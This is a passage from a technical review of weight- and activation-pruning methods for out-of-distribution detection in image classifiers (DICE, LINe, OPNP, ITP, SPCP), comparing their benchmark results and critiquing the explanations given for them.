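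On ImageNet, dropping whole neurons at random gave an FPR95 of 83.91%. Dropping the neurons whose weight vectors had the smallest norms gave an FPR95 of 90.80% and an AUROC of 49.15%, about chance level. A neuron's weights are a poor measure of its usefulness without its activations, and deleting a neuron removes its useful weights along with its useless ones.

When Sun and Li varied p, the fraction of weights removed, most of the improvement from keeping only the top k weights came from removing the lowest 10%. Performance then changed little over a wide range of p and got worse at p = 0.99.

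ITP's first step is a global mask much like DICE's, but built from per-class averages. Xu and Yang tested this mask alone and got FPR95 values of 21.29% on CIFAR-10, 53.60% on CIFAR-100 and 33.96% on ImageNet. These are close to DICE's results, but Xu and Yang chose to remove only 10%, 20% and 30% of the weights, respectively, while DICE removed 90%, 90% and 70%.

They also varied the fraction of weights in the mask on ImageNet, with ITP's second step, the test of individual contributions, set so leniently that it probably changed little. FPR95 stayed between 33% and 36% as the fraction grew from 10% to 70%, and rose to 40.23% at 90%.

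The lowest tenth of contributions are almost certainly negative. Much of DICE's success therefore comes from removing the most negative contributions, and rather little comes from keeping only a few of the most positive ones. This also fits the weaker results of magnitude pruning, which keeps large negative weights.

This result does not fit the worked example, where deleting just the two negative weights (the "Top 6" column) raised the scores of two OOD images and left the familiar image's score unchanged. Real networks evidently behave differently, at least on these test sets. Whether a deletion helps depends on how much the deleted terms would have subtracted from the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, which their signs alone don't determine.

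### Does lower variance explain the gain?

Sun and Li explain DICE through the variance of the logits. Fix a class c and let v_i be the contribution of neuron i to its logit on a randomly chosen OOD image, with variance σ_i². The bias is a constant and has no effect on variance. Number the neurons from the lowest average contribution on ID data to the highest, and suppose that DICE removes the first t. The full logit is the sum of all m terms and the masked logit is the sum of the last m − t. If the terms are independent, their variances add, so

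Var(f_c) − Var(f_c^DICE) = σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_t².

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the masked logit varies less over OOD images, and fewer of them should reach the high values typical of ID images.

Variance reduction alone cannot explain why DICE works. The algebra is correct, but the result doesn't depend on how the weights are ranked. If the terms are independent, removing any set of weights lowers the variance by the sum of the removed variances. The same proof therefore applies to the random masks that raised FPR95 to 62.12% on CIFAR-10 and the lowest-contribution masks that raised it to 91.87%. Removing every weight would reduce the variance to zero and give every image the same score.

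A detector needs the gap between the average ID and OOD scores to be large relative to the spread of the scores. A mask can lower the spread and still ruin the detector. Suppose the mask in the worked example keeps only the weights from neuron 3 to A and from neuron 4 to B, again two out of eight. The class A image now scores 0.89 and the OOD image (1, 1, 3, 3) scores 3.69, so their order is reversed.

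A simple model shows why random deletion should be harmful. Suppose a score is the sum of m independent terms, and each term is higher by δ on average for ID images and has standard deviation σ on both kinds of image. The gap between the averages is mδ, but the spread is only σ√m, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The ratio of gap to spread is

d = (δ/σ) √m.

Keeping a random tenth of the terms shrinks the gap to a tenth but the spread only to about a third, so d falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If the scores are normally distributed, FPR95 equals Φ(1.645 − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. We can therefore calculate d from the plain energy score's FPR95, reduce it according to the fraction of weights kept, and predict the FPR95 for a random mask. The predictions are about 82% on CIFAR-10, 90% on CIFAR-100 and 81% on ImageNet, where the mask keeps 30%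 of the weights. Sun and Li measured 62.12%, 77.48% and 76.28%. The model correctly predicts that random masking makes detection worse, but it overestimates the damage, as one might expect given that it ignores correlations and treats the energy score as a single sum.

DICE avoids this damage because its mask removes terms without shrinking the gap. Sun and Li measured the average largest logit on CIFAR-100 images and subtracted the average largest logit on OOD images, taking the mean over the six OOD sets:

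| Fraction of weights removed | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average largest logit | 6.67 | 7.36 | 8.04 | 7.99 | 7.28 | 7.92 |

Even after DICE removes 90% of the weights, the gap is 19% larger than before. The reported standard deviation of the OOD energy scores also falls as p rises, even when divided by the average ID score. This division matters because halving all the weights and biases would halve the standard deviation of every logit without changing which image has the larger top logit.

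Sun and Li attribute DICE's better separation to both smaller variance and a larger gap in means. This explanation is reasonable, but they don't report the corresponding gaps for random or magnitude-based masks, which would allow a direct test. They also argue that lower variance in each logit will enlarge the gap between ID and OOD energy scores. This does not follow, because two distributions can become narrower while their means stay the same.

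Their paper says that variance reduction "provably explains" DICE's effectiveness. The version in Sun's (2023) thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, says "probably explains", which is more accurate, whether or not the change was deliberate.

### Correlated contributions

The independence assumption is also questionable, because neurons in a trained network often respond to related features. When terms are correlated, deleting a weight can raise the variance. For example, if v_2 always equals −v_1, their sum never varies, but deleting v_2 leaves the full variance of v_1. Something similar could happen on a larger scale in DICE. If two neurons tend to be active together, and one has a positive weight to a class while the other has a negative weight to it, their fluctuations partly cancel, but the mask typically deletes the negative weight.

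Sun and Li extend their formula to cover this. The variance reduction becomes

σ_1² + … + σ_t² + 2 Σ_all Cov(v_i, v_j) − 2 Σ_kept Cov(v_i, v_j),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of neurons and the second over pairs that the mask keeps. The result depends on the data, and it can be negative if the deleted terms were cancelling others.

Sun and Li estimated the covariances on SVHN and found that most were close to zero. The remaining entries added up to 6.8 over all neurons and 2.2 over the kept ones. Because the total is positive and shrinks when neurons are dropped, DICE reduces the variance by more than the formula for independent variables predicts. Sun and Li take the many near-zero covariances as a sign of independence. Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent, but this doesn't affect the result because the variance of a sum involves only covariances. The use of a single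 OOD dataset is a more serious limitation, since SVHN contains only images of digits and natural scenes might activate a different mixture of neurons.

### One mask for each class

DICE ranks the weights for all classes together and keeps the top k, so some classes can keep more weights than others. Suppose one class has three weights with an average contribution of 2 each, and another has sixty with an average contribution of 0.1 each. Both total 6, but a global threshold of 0.5 keeps all of the first class's weights and none of the second's.

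Lakkapragada, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements*, identified this as a flaw. If a class has no contribution in the top k, its whole column of the weight matrix becomes zero. They write that the network then never predicts the class. More precisely, the masked logit of that class equals its bias for every image, so the class is only a constant in the detection score. The original last layer can still assign the label, but the detection score for an image of that class then depends on the weights of other classes, and a detector may well reject the image as unfamiliar.

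A variant, DICE-COL, uses the same contribution table but applies the threshold within each column. For each class, it removes the fraction p of weights with the lowest contributions, so every class keeps the same number. For a ResNet-18 with 512 neurons and p = 0.9, each class keeps about 51 weights. In the four-neuron example, keeping one weight per class gives the same mask as keeping two overall, because the classes are symmetric.

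Lakkapragada and colleagues tested DICE-COL with p = 0.9 on the OpenOOD benchmark. The AUROC values, with ImageNet-200 standing for the 200-class subset, were:

| ID data | Near-OOD, DICE | Near-OOD, DICE-COL | Far-OOD, DICE | Far-OOD, DICE-COL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.34% | 84.15% | 84.23% | 88.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.38% | 79.10% | 80.01% | 80.06% |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.78% | 81.73% | 90.80% | 90.80% |
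| ImageNet | 73.07% | 73.65% | 90.95% | 90.86% |

Only CIFAR-10 shows a clear improvement. Even there, DICE-COL still does worse than the plain energy score, for which Zhang and colleagues report 87.58% on near-OOD images and 91.21% on far-OOD images.

Emptied columns could produce this pattern. Each CIFAR-10 class supplies a tenth of the ID images, so if one class's images scored no better than chance, overall AUROC would drop by about four points, roughly the size of the improvement. One emptied class among ImageNet's thousand would lower it by only about 0.04 points. However, Lakkapragada and colleagues do not report how many columns DICE emptied. Detection could also be worse for a class that keeps only a few weights, and DICE-COL would correct that as well.

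The two masks may also have used different values of p. The DICE figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, and the OpenOOD software can choose a method's settings automatically from validation images. If it chose a p other than 0.9 for DICE on CIFAR-10, part of the improvement comes from the different p rather than the separate thresholds. Running both masks at the same p and counting the empty columns would show whether the separate thresholds account for the improvement.

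## Choosing neurons and weights separately for each predicted class

DICE-COL gives every class its own quota of weights, but it still scores all images with one mask. LINe instead chooses the mask for each image based on the class the network predicts, so it computes the detection score using only the neurons and weights that matter for that class. It also clips activations, as ReAct does.

### From a first prediction to a score

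LINe computes its masks once, from the neuron contributions L_ic (essentially the size of the neuron's weight to class c times its average activation on images of that class). The neuron mask m(c) keeps the neurons with the highest contributions to c. The weight mask M(c) keeps the weights with the highest values of L_ic w_ik. It covers the weights to every class k, not just c, so each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a weight mask with about two million entries. A detector can rebuild the mask for one class from the contributions and the weights, so it doesn't have to store them all.

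For a new image x, Ahn and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the original network and note the class c with the largest logit.
2. Take the neuron mask m(c) and the weight mask M(c).
3. Clip the activations at a threshold δ.
4. Set the masked neurons and weights to zero and compute all the logits again.
5. Take the energy score of the new logits.

The new logit of class k is

f_k^LINe(x) = Σ_i M_ik(c) w_ik m_i(c) min(h_i(x), δ) + b_k.

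On ImageNet, δ is 0.8, and the masks remove 10% of the neurons and 10% of the weights. On CIFAR-10 they remove 90% of each, and on CIFAR-100 they remove 10% of the neurons and 90% of the weights.

The four-neuron classifier from the DICE example shows how the two methods differ. Its weights are (2, −1, 1, 0.5) to class A and (−1, 2, 0.5, 1) to class B. Images of class A have activations (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2), so LINe's neuron contributions to A are 6, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose each class's masks remove one neuron and one weight, and activations are clipped at δ = 1. For an image that the classifier labels A, LINe then drops neuron 2 and the weight from neuron 1 to B, whose value of L_ic w_ik is −6. A class A image has clipped activations of (1, 0, 0.2, 0.2), which give logits of 2.3 for A and 0.3 for B, and a score of 2.43.

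| Activations | DICE, top 2 weights | LINe |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2), class A | 6.00 | 2.43 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), OOD | 8.00 | 2.13 |
| (1, 1, 3, 3), OOD | 2.69 | 3.63 |
| (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2), OOD | 6.69 | 2.43 |

The last two images have equal logits for A and B, and LINe's score is the same whichever label they get.

LINe detects the image (4, 0, 0, 0), which DICE misses. After clipping, neuron 1 adds no more to the score than it does for a familiar image, and the small contributions of neurons 3 and 4 are missing. But LINe misses (1, 1, 3, 3), which DICE detects easily. LINe relies on unfamiliar images strongly activating fewer neurons than familiar images do, and this image strongly activates more.

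### Counting active neurons

Ahn and colleagues call a neuron active if its activation is above zero. They counted the active neurons in a ResNet-50's feature vector for each image and plotted histograms of the counts. Most neurons were active on ImageNet images, but fewer were on Textures and the iNaturalist plants. They suggest this is because each class has its own high-level features, many of which an unfamiliar image lacks.

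However, an activation above zero is a weak sign of a class-specific feature. Each activation in this feature vector is an average over positions in the image, so it is zero only if the neuron responds nowhere. In the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues used for ReAct, 90% of activations on ID data were above 0.06. An ImageNet image therefore activates at least 90% of the 2,048 neurons on average, and most of these can't be specific to its class. The count seems to measure how widely an image activates the network, regardless of its class.

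Clipping makes the detection score more like such a count. Suppose five neurons each have a weight of 1 to some class. A familiar image gives them activations of 1.2, 0.9, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and an unfamiliar one gives them 5, 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Both logits are 5.4. With clipping at 0.8, the familiar image's logit becomes 4.0 and the other image's becomes 1.2. In general, the clipped activations contribute

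Σ_i w_ic min(h_i, δ) = δ Σ_{h_i ≥ δ} w_ic + Σ_{h_i < δ} w_ic h_i

to the logit of class c. The sum multiplied by δ is a count of the neurons that reach the threshold, with each neuron counted according to its weight. The remaining sum treats weaker activations as before. According to Sun and colleagues' percentiles, only 15% to 20% of ID activations exceed 0.8, so LINe's score on ImageNet is still far from a count of all active neurons.

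Lowering δ brings the score closer to that count. With both masks in place, Ahn and colleagues measured these average FPR95 values on ImageNet:

| δ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | No clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 41.18% | 23.43% | 20.70% | 21.69% | 26.96% | 31.88% | 44.88% |

Detection is much worse with a threshold of 0.1, which most ID activations reach, than with 0.8, so the differences between activations below 0.8 seem to be useful. This evidence is not conclusive, because a low threshold also shrinks the logits. When all logits are small, the energy score depends on their average over all classes instead of mainly on the largest one, and this could harm detection by itself.

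The masks make low thresholds much less harmful. With clipping alone, Sun and colleagues got an FPR95 of 74.62% at a threshold of 0.50, while LINe still does well at 0.4. A plausible reason is that the weight mask deletes the most negative weights, which make active neurons lower the score. With fewer such weights, the score rises more consistently with the number of active neurons, as Ahn and colleagues intend.

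Sun and colleagues instead argued that clipping helps because it limits the abnormally large activations of OOD images. Both effects occur in the five-neuron example and may occur in real networks. Using the count alone as a detection score would help separate them, but Ahn and colleagues do not report this test.

Giving activations equal values can also help without any counting. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ASH-B, which keeps a fixed share of each image's strongest activations and sets them all to their average. The number of neurons kept is the same for every image, so the count carries no information. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ASH-B had an average FPR95 of 37.11%, compared with 42.46% for ReAct and 50.46% for the energy score. On CIFAR-10, it did far worse than the energy score, at 81.48% against 48.24%.

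Images that differ from the training data can activate more neurons than ordinary images do. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes histograms for the class "king penguin" in an InceptionV3 network. Many more neurons were active on ImageNet-R images than on ordinary ImageNet images. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, so a detector of new classes should accept its penguins, and the result covers only one class. In many newer networks, the number of active neurons is poorly defined because activations can be negative. Guglielmo and Masana list ten accurate ImageNet models, and only two have feature vectors without negative values.

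### Results on the older test suites

Ahn and colleagues used the same networks and test sets as Sun and Li. DICE combined with ReAct is the closest comparison, because it also clips activations. The average FPR95 values were:

| ID data | Energy | DICE | DICE + ReAct | LINe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.55% | 20.83% | 16.48% | 14.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.45% | 49.72% | 49.57% | 35.67% |
| ImageNet | 58.41% | 34.75% | 27.25% | 20.70% |

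LINe's AUROC values were 96.99%, 88.67% and 95.03%. The paper's text gives LINe's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 as 14.05%, but that figure is the improvement over DICE.

On ImageNet, LINe beat DICE + ReAct on all four OOD sets, with FPR95 ranging from 12.26% on the iNaturalist plants to 28.52% on Places. On MobileNetV2, a smaller ImageNet network, LINe's average FPR95 was about two points lower (29.60% against 31.64%), but it did slightly worse than DICE + ReAct on SUN and Places.

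Despite its good CIFAR averages, LINe did worse than the plain energy score on the Places365 scenes with both CIFAR networks. FPR95 rose from 39.40% to 43.78% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.20% to 88.50% on CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell from 77.72% to 63.93%. DICE + ReAct did even worse on these scenes, so the problem isn't specific to class-dependent masks.

### What clipping and pruning each contribute

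Ahn and colleagues also tested LINe on ImageNet with some of its parts switched off:

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| Both masks, no clipping | 44.88% | 89.14% |
| Clipping alone | 35.40% | 91.86% |
| Clipping and neuron mask | 26.88% | 93.77% |
| Clipping and weight mask | 23.19% | 94.57% |
| Clipping and both masks | 20.70% | 95.03% |

Clipping has the largest effect, lowering FPR95 by 23 points on its own and by 24 points when added to the two masks. The masks lower it by about 14 points without clipping and 15 with it, so clipping and pruning seem to correct largely different errors. Adding the neuron mask to the weight mask lowers FPR95 by only about 2.5 points.

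The figure for clipping alone was probably measured at LINe's threshold of 0.8, since it fits Sun and colleagues' results at nearby thresholds (34.08% at 0.84 and 41.51% at 0.72). Clipping alone reached 31.43% at ReAct's threshold of 1.0, so the masks' advantage over well-tuned clipping is about 11 points.

These results don't support the claim that a ranking based on Shapley values is better than DICE's. Ahn and colleagues' evidence for the claim is that clipping with their weight mask gives 23.19%, while DICE + ReAct gives 27.25%. But besides using a different ranking, LINe removes 10% of the weights instead of DICE's 70%, uses a mask that depends on the predicted class, and probably has a lower clipping threshold.

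Without clipping, DICE does better than LINe's two masks, with an FPR95 of 34.75% compared with 44.88%. Different pruning rates may explain part of this gap, but DICE still reached 40.25% when Sun and Li removed only 10% of the weights. Averaging within classes probably doesn't explain LINe's higher FPR95, because Xu and Yang got 33.96% from a fixed mask based on per-class averages. Unlike Xu and Yang's mask, LINe's masks use absolute values, remove whole neurons and change with the predicted class, and any of these differences could be responsible.

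We can't yet conclude that LINe's ranking is worse than DICE's, because Ahn and colleagues tuned the pruning rates with clipping switched on. They chose 10% for both masks from a grid of settings. That choice gave the full method's 20.70%, while removing 30% of the weights instead gave 28.43%. Other rates might work much better without clipping, but Ahn and colleagues do not report a search for them. A fair comparison would give both rankings the same clipping threshold and tune the pruning rate separately for each. The 20.70% may also be somewhat optimistic, because the grid results are averaged over the OOD test sets themselves and the paper describes no separate validation images.

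### When the first prediction is wrong

The network cannot predict the correct label for an image from a new class, so LINe always applies the masks of some other class. If that class were random, the mismatch would probably help detection, since few of the selected neurons would respond strongly to the image.

The class a network predicts for an OOD input is usually not random, though. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) studied a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each feature vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. For each class, they took the 5% of features with the highest average activation as its core features. Plant photographs from iNaturalist that the transformer labelled "plant pot" clearly activated the core features of plant pots, but barely activated those of rosehips.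 Across all classes, OOD images activated the core features of their predicted class more weakly than ID images did, but much more strongly than they activated those of other classes.

If this also holds for the networks LINe uses, LINe compares an unfamiliar image with the class whose features it matches best. The comparison can still work, because the image may activate fewer of that class's neurons or activate them more weakly. But the mask often keeps the dominant weights that Xu and Yang blame for confident wrong labels. Clipping limits how much each of these weights can add, but it cannot help if the image activates most of the class's important neurons normally.

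A class-specific mask can also remove evidence against the predicted class, as DICE's mask does for the image (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2) in the worked example. If the network labels this image A, LINe removes neuron 2, which is inactive on class A images and so contributes nothing to A. This leaves (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2), the same activations as a familiar class A image, so no later step can distinguish the two images.

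How much the predicted class matters depends on the pruning rate. On ImageNet, each neuron mask removes about 205 of 2,048 neurons, so any two classes' masks share at least 80% of the neurons. On CIFAR-10, each mask keeps only about 34 of 342 neurons, so two classes' masks could share none. If they share none, a small change to an image whose top two logits are nearly equal could replace the whole mask and change the score abruptly.

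In-distribution images can also get the wrong masks, because LINe chooses masks by predicted class and the ResNet-50 mislabels about a quarter of ImageNet's test images. The masks of different ImageNet classes overlap heavily, which probably limits the harm. Scoring the mislabeled images with the masks of their true classes would measure the harm directly, but Ahn and colleagues do not report such a test.

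## Removing or capping the largest contributions

DICE and LINe keep the weights that contribute most on familiar images, so both can miss an OOD image that produces large contributions from those weights. Xu and Yang show that this can happen in a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. They plotted the contributions of one important weight for the class "airplane" and found that it contributed far more on some images from Textures than it normally does on airplanes. The plot covers only one weight and uses activations from before the ReLU, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

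Three methods remove or limit the largest contributions. OPNP deletes the weights and neurons with the highest and lowest sensitivity. ITP deletes contributions that are unusually high for the class in question. Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns (SPCP) retrains the classifier with an upper limit on every contribution.

### Deleting both ends of the sensitivity ranking

In the last layer, a weight's sensitivity M_ic is the average of the class probability times the activation. Chen and colleagues found that most weights have sensitivities near zero, while the highest is nearly 20 times the average. This held for both a ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 neurons feeding its last layer. They regard the least sensitive weights as redundant and the most sensitive ones as a source of overfitting, so OPNP sets

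w_ic = 0 if M_ic < Ω_min or M_ic > Ω_max

and leaves all other weights unchanged. It applies the same rule to neurons, using their sensitivities O_i and a separate pair of thresholds. The detection score is the energy score of the pruned last layer. As in DICE, the mask is the same for every image.

These are the average results on the ImageNet suite:

| Method | ResNet-50, FPR95 | ResNet-50, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR95 | ViT-B/16, AUROC |
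|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41% | 86.17% | 32.09% | 92.71% |
| DICE | 34.75% | 90.77% | 28.40% | 93.91% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 92.95% | 26.34% | 94.40% |
| OPNP, weights only | 34.00% | 92.83% | 24.49% | 94.20% |
| OPNP, neurons only | 29.12% | 93.61% | 26.20% | 93.62% |
| OPNP, both | 25.93% | 94.20% | 25.19% | 94.16% |

On the ResNet-50, pruning neurons helps more than pruning weights, and pruning both is best. On the transformer, pruning both gives a slightly higher FPR95 than pruning weights alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transformer has less to remove because it has fewer neurons and no ReLU before its last layer. OPNP does poorly on Textures with both networks. Its FPR95 is 36.17% on the ResNet-50, compared with 31.72% for DICE, and 38.76% on the transformer, where even the plain energy score does better, at 33.54%.

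OPNP also improved detection with the energy score on two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR. It lowered the average FPR95 from 9.14% to 6.61% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.13% to 24.67% on CIFAR-100.

Deleting the most sensitive 1% of weights, about 20 per class, lowers the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 4.53 points, and deleting the most sensitive 5% lowers it by almost 20 points. Deleting the least sensitive 20% lowers it by only 0.27 points. Yet Chen and colleagues found that deleting just the most sensitive 0.5% clearly improves detection, so weights that help the network choose between known classes can also make unfamiliar images harder to detect.

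Part of OPNP's improvement comes from deleting weights of any kind. Chen and colleagues compared it with other ways of choosing what to delete, trying several pruning percentages for each and reporting the best. The FPR95 values for the ResNet-50, which start from 59.26% on SUN and 64.92% on Places, were:

| What is deleted | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.42% | 54.40% |
| Weights of smallest magnitude | 43.36% | 51.86% |
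| Weights chosen by sensitivity | 30.40% | 40.76% |
| Random neurons | 52.44% | 53.92% |
| Neurons of smallest norm | 47.76% | 52.84% |
| Neurons chosen by sensitivity | 26.67% | 32.69% |

Random deletion accounts for about a third of the weight-pruning improvement on SUN. This is surprising, since Sun and Li found that random masks made detection much worse on ImageNet. They used DICE's pruning rate of 70%, so random masks may help when they remove fewer weights. The simple model of independent terms doesn't predict this benefit, because in that model every random deletion makes detection worse.

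### Why OPNP might work

Chen and colleagues argue that deleting the least sensitive weights lowers the logits of OOD images more than those of ID images. For each deleted weight, their estimate of the drop multiplies sensitivity, absolute weight and activation, but the actual drop is the sum of the deleted contributions. The estimate can therefore differ from the actual drop in both size and sign. For example, deleting a weight of −0.5 with a sensitivity of 0.0002, leading from a neuron with activation 1, raises the logit by 0.5, but the estimate is a drop of 0.0001. Because it uses the absolute weight, the estimate can never be a rise when activations are non-negative, as they are in the ResNet-50.

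Chen and colleagues plotted energy scores before and after applying OPNP, and the scores increased for both ID and OOD images. The plots show the full method, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the least sensitive weights. Still, removing those weights should raise the scores if many of them are negative. A weight has low sensitivity when its neuron is rarely active on images of its class, and training tends to make such a weight negative because the neuron's activity is evidence for some other class.

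Xu and Yang correctly explain that the fixed mask in ITP helps if the deleted contributions add up to more on OOD images than on ID images. This condition also covers negative contributions. If the deleted terms sum to −3 on an ID image and −1 on an OOD image, deleting them raises the two logits by 3 and 1, and the gap between them grows by 2. Xu and Yang assume that the condition holds instead of measuring it. Sun and Li's results on CIFAR-100 provide some support for it, because deleting the lowest tenth of contributions widened the gap between the average largest logits on ID and OOD images.

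Chen and colleagues measure the sensitivity of the deleted weights, which averages 0.00024 on OOD images and 0.00018 on ID images, but they don't measure the deleted contributions. (The caption of their plot describes these weights as the most sensitive 20%, but values this low fit the least sensitive ones better.) A higher sensitivity doesn't imply a higher contribution, because sensitivity also depends on the class probabilities. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on two images. The network assigns the first image to one of ten classes with full confidence and gives all ten classes equal probability on the second. The neuron's weights to the other nine classes have a sensitivity of 0 on the first image and 0.1 on the second, although every contribution is the same on both images. OOD images often produce less confident predictions, so this effect alone could explain the difference.

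Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for why deleting the most sensitive weights helps. They argue that it makes the network's output change less steeply with its parameters, which researchers have linked to better generalisation. But accuracy on the test images fell with every deletion they tried, so the pruned layer doesn't generalise better in the ordinary sense. They also compare pruning to regularisation because both shrink the weights, but deleting random weights shrinks them too and helps much less. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no theoretical guarantee.

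Another possible explanation comes from the neuron formula. O_i is proportional to a neuron's average activation, so OPNP deletes the neurons that are most active across all ID images, whatever their weights. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues deleted the top 30% of neurons, about 614 of 2,048. Deleting highly active neurons helped much more than deleting the least active ones, which made little difference. A neuron that is strongly active on nearly every image provides little information about which class is present, but its fluctuations affect every image's detection score.

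OPNP is similar to ReAct, which limits large activations, and the two methods seem to overlap. Adding ReAct lowers FPR95 on ResNet-50 by 7.5 points for DICE but by only 2.8 points for OPNP, from 25.93% to 23.12%.

Deleting the most active neurons would make OOD detection fail in the four-neuron classifier from the DICE example. Neurons 1 and 2 have the highest average activation and are the only ones that distinguish the classes. Without them, a class A image scores 0.99 and the OOD image (1, 1, 3, 3) scores 5.19. OPNP's success suggests that large networks, unlike this one, have many highly active neurons that are not specific to any class.

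### Testing each contribution against its class

OPNP's deletions are fixed in advance, so they don't adjust for an image that makes one of the remaining weights contribute too much. ITP adds a test that runs separately on each image.

ITP starts with a fixed mask like DICE's but built from per-class averages. For a new image, it then computes the z-score of each remaining contribution, which is the number of standard deviations the contribution lies above its class average. If the z-score is greater than a threshold λ, ITP deletes the contribution. With M_ic for the fixed mask, and T_ic(x) equal to 1 if the contribution passes the test and 0 if it fails, the logits are

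f_c^ITP(x) = Σ_i M_ic T_ic(x) w_ic h_i(x) + b_c.

The detection score is again the energy score. Xu and Yang use λ = 2.2 on CIFAR-10, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet.

In the four-neuron example, DICE misses the OOD image with activations (4, 0, 0, 0), whose logit of 8 for class A comes through a single weight. On class A images, the same weight contributes 6 on average. If the standard deviation is 1, the image's z-score is (8 − 6) / 1 = 2. This exceeds 1.5, so ITP deletes the contribution. Both logits are then 0, and the score falls from 8.0 to log 2 = 0.69. If the standard deviation for the corresponding weight to class B is also 1, the four images score as follows:

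| Activations | DICE, top 2 weights | ITP, same mask and λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2), class A | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), OOD | 8.00 | 0.69 |
| (1, 1, 3, 3), OOD | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2), OOD | 6.69 | 6.69 |

ITP now detects two of the three OOD images. It still misses (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2) because each of that image's contributions is normal for its own class, and only the combination is unusual.

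Deletion also creates a sharp cutoff. A class A image with a first activation of 3.7 has a z-score of 1.4 and a detection score of 7.40. If the activation rises to 3.8, the z-score becomes 1.6 and the detection score drops to 0.69, although the image looks more like class A. If the contributions were Gaussian, the detector would reject the roughly 7% of class A images above the threshold of 1.5. The cutoff has less effect in a network with hundreds or thousands of neurons, because each familiar image loses only some of its contributions.

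Each weight leads to one class, and ITP's test compares the weight's contribution with its contributions on images of that class. So unlike LINe, ITP doesn't need to predict a class before choosing what to delete. On the same image, the contribution of a neuron that detects wheels may pass the test for "truck" and fail it for "cat". For an image of a familiar truck, ITP can therefore delete many contributions to the wrong classes while keeping most of the evidence for "truck".

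The test has little effect on negative weights. A negative contribution gets a high z-score when it is closer to zero than usual, so ITP deletes small negative contributions and keeps the unusually large ones.

Xu and Yang tested the mask and the z-score test separately and together. The average FPR95 values were:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 26.55% | 68.45% | 58.41% |
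| Mask only | 21.29% | 53.60% | 33.96% |
| z-score test only | 19.16% | 53.73% | 51.38% |
| Both | 16.96% | 35.03% | 22.51% |

On ImageNet, the test lowers FPR95 by 7 points on its own and by more than 11 when added to the mask. Xu and Yang suggest that noise interferes more with the test in a ResNet-50 because its feature vector is much longer than that of the DenseNet-101 they used for CIFAR.

The one-sided test may also cause part of the problem. It deletes large positive contributions but keeps large negative ones, so without a mask the negative ones have more influence on what remains. Xu and Yang's results with a very strict threshold of λ = 0.5 fit this explanation. FPR95 on ImageNet was 73.19% when the mask deleted the lowest 10% of contributions and 34.19% when it deleted the lowest 30%.

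The full method does best on images that differ plainly from ImageNet. It lowers FPR95 from 55.72% to 11.53% on the iNaturalist plants and from 53.72% to 17.06% on Textures. On the SUN and Places scenes, it reaches 25.82% and 35.63%, slightly worse than ReAct. Xu and Yang also tested ITP on OpenOOD with a ResNet-50. Far-OOD FPR95 fell from 38.40% to 27.42%, but near-OOD FPR95 barely changed (68.56% and 67.52%). A near-OOD image may trigger the weights of a similar class about as strongly as that class's own images do, in which case the test would detect nothing unusual.

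ITP also helps some detection scores much more than others. On ImageNet, it lowers FPR95 from 58.05% to 26.43% when the score is the largest logit, but only from 66.95% to 62.44% when the score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, so ITP seems to work mainly by changing the overall level of the logits.

Xu and Yang's theoretical argument for the test is weaker than these results. They show that deleting high z-scores lowers the average of z³, which measures how far a distribution stretches to the right. But every deleted z-score is positive, so the average must fall for both ID and OOD images. The argument doesn't explain why the two groups become easier to separate.

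*Gradient Short-Circuit (2025)* addresses the same weakness by changing the feature vector instead of the weights. According to the paper, an OOD image may happen to match high-level features and mislead any score based on the last layer. The method uses gradients to determine how to alter each image's features, then estimates the new outputs with a first-order approximation, which avoids a second pass through the network.

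### Capping contributions during training

ITP has to work with whatever contributions the classifier has learned to produce. With SPCP, Xu and Yang try to change what it learns. They replace each contribution with

min(w_ic h_i(x), λ)

and compute each logit as the sum of these capped values plus the bias. The cap applies during both training and testing, and it has no effect on negative contributions.

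Once a contribution exceeds λ, increasing the weight or the activation no longer raises the logit. The gradient through that term is zero, so training can raise the logit further only by strengthening other contributions. The cap therefore favors spreading the evidence for a class over more neurons.

The right value of λ changes as the weights grow, so Xu and Yang update it after every batch:

λ_new = β λ_old + (1 − β) q.

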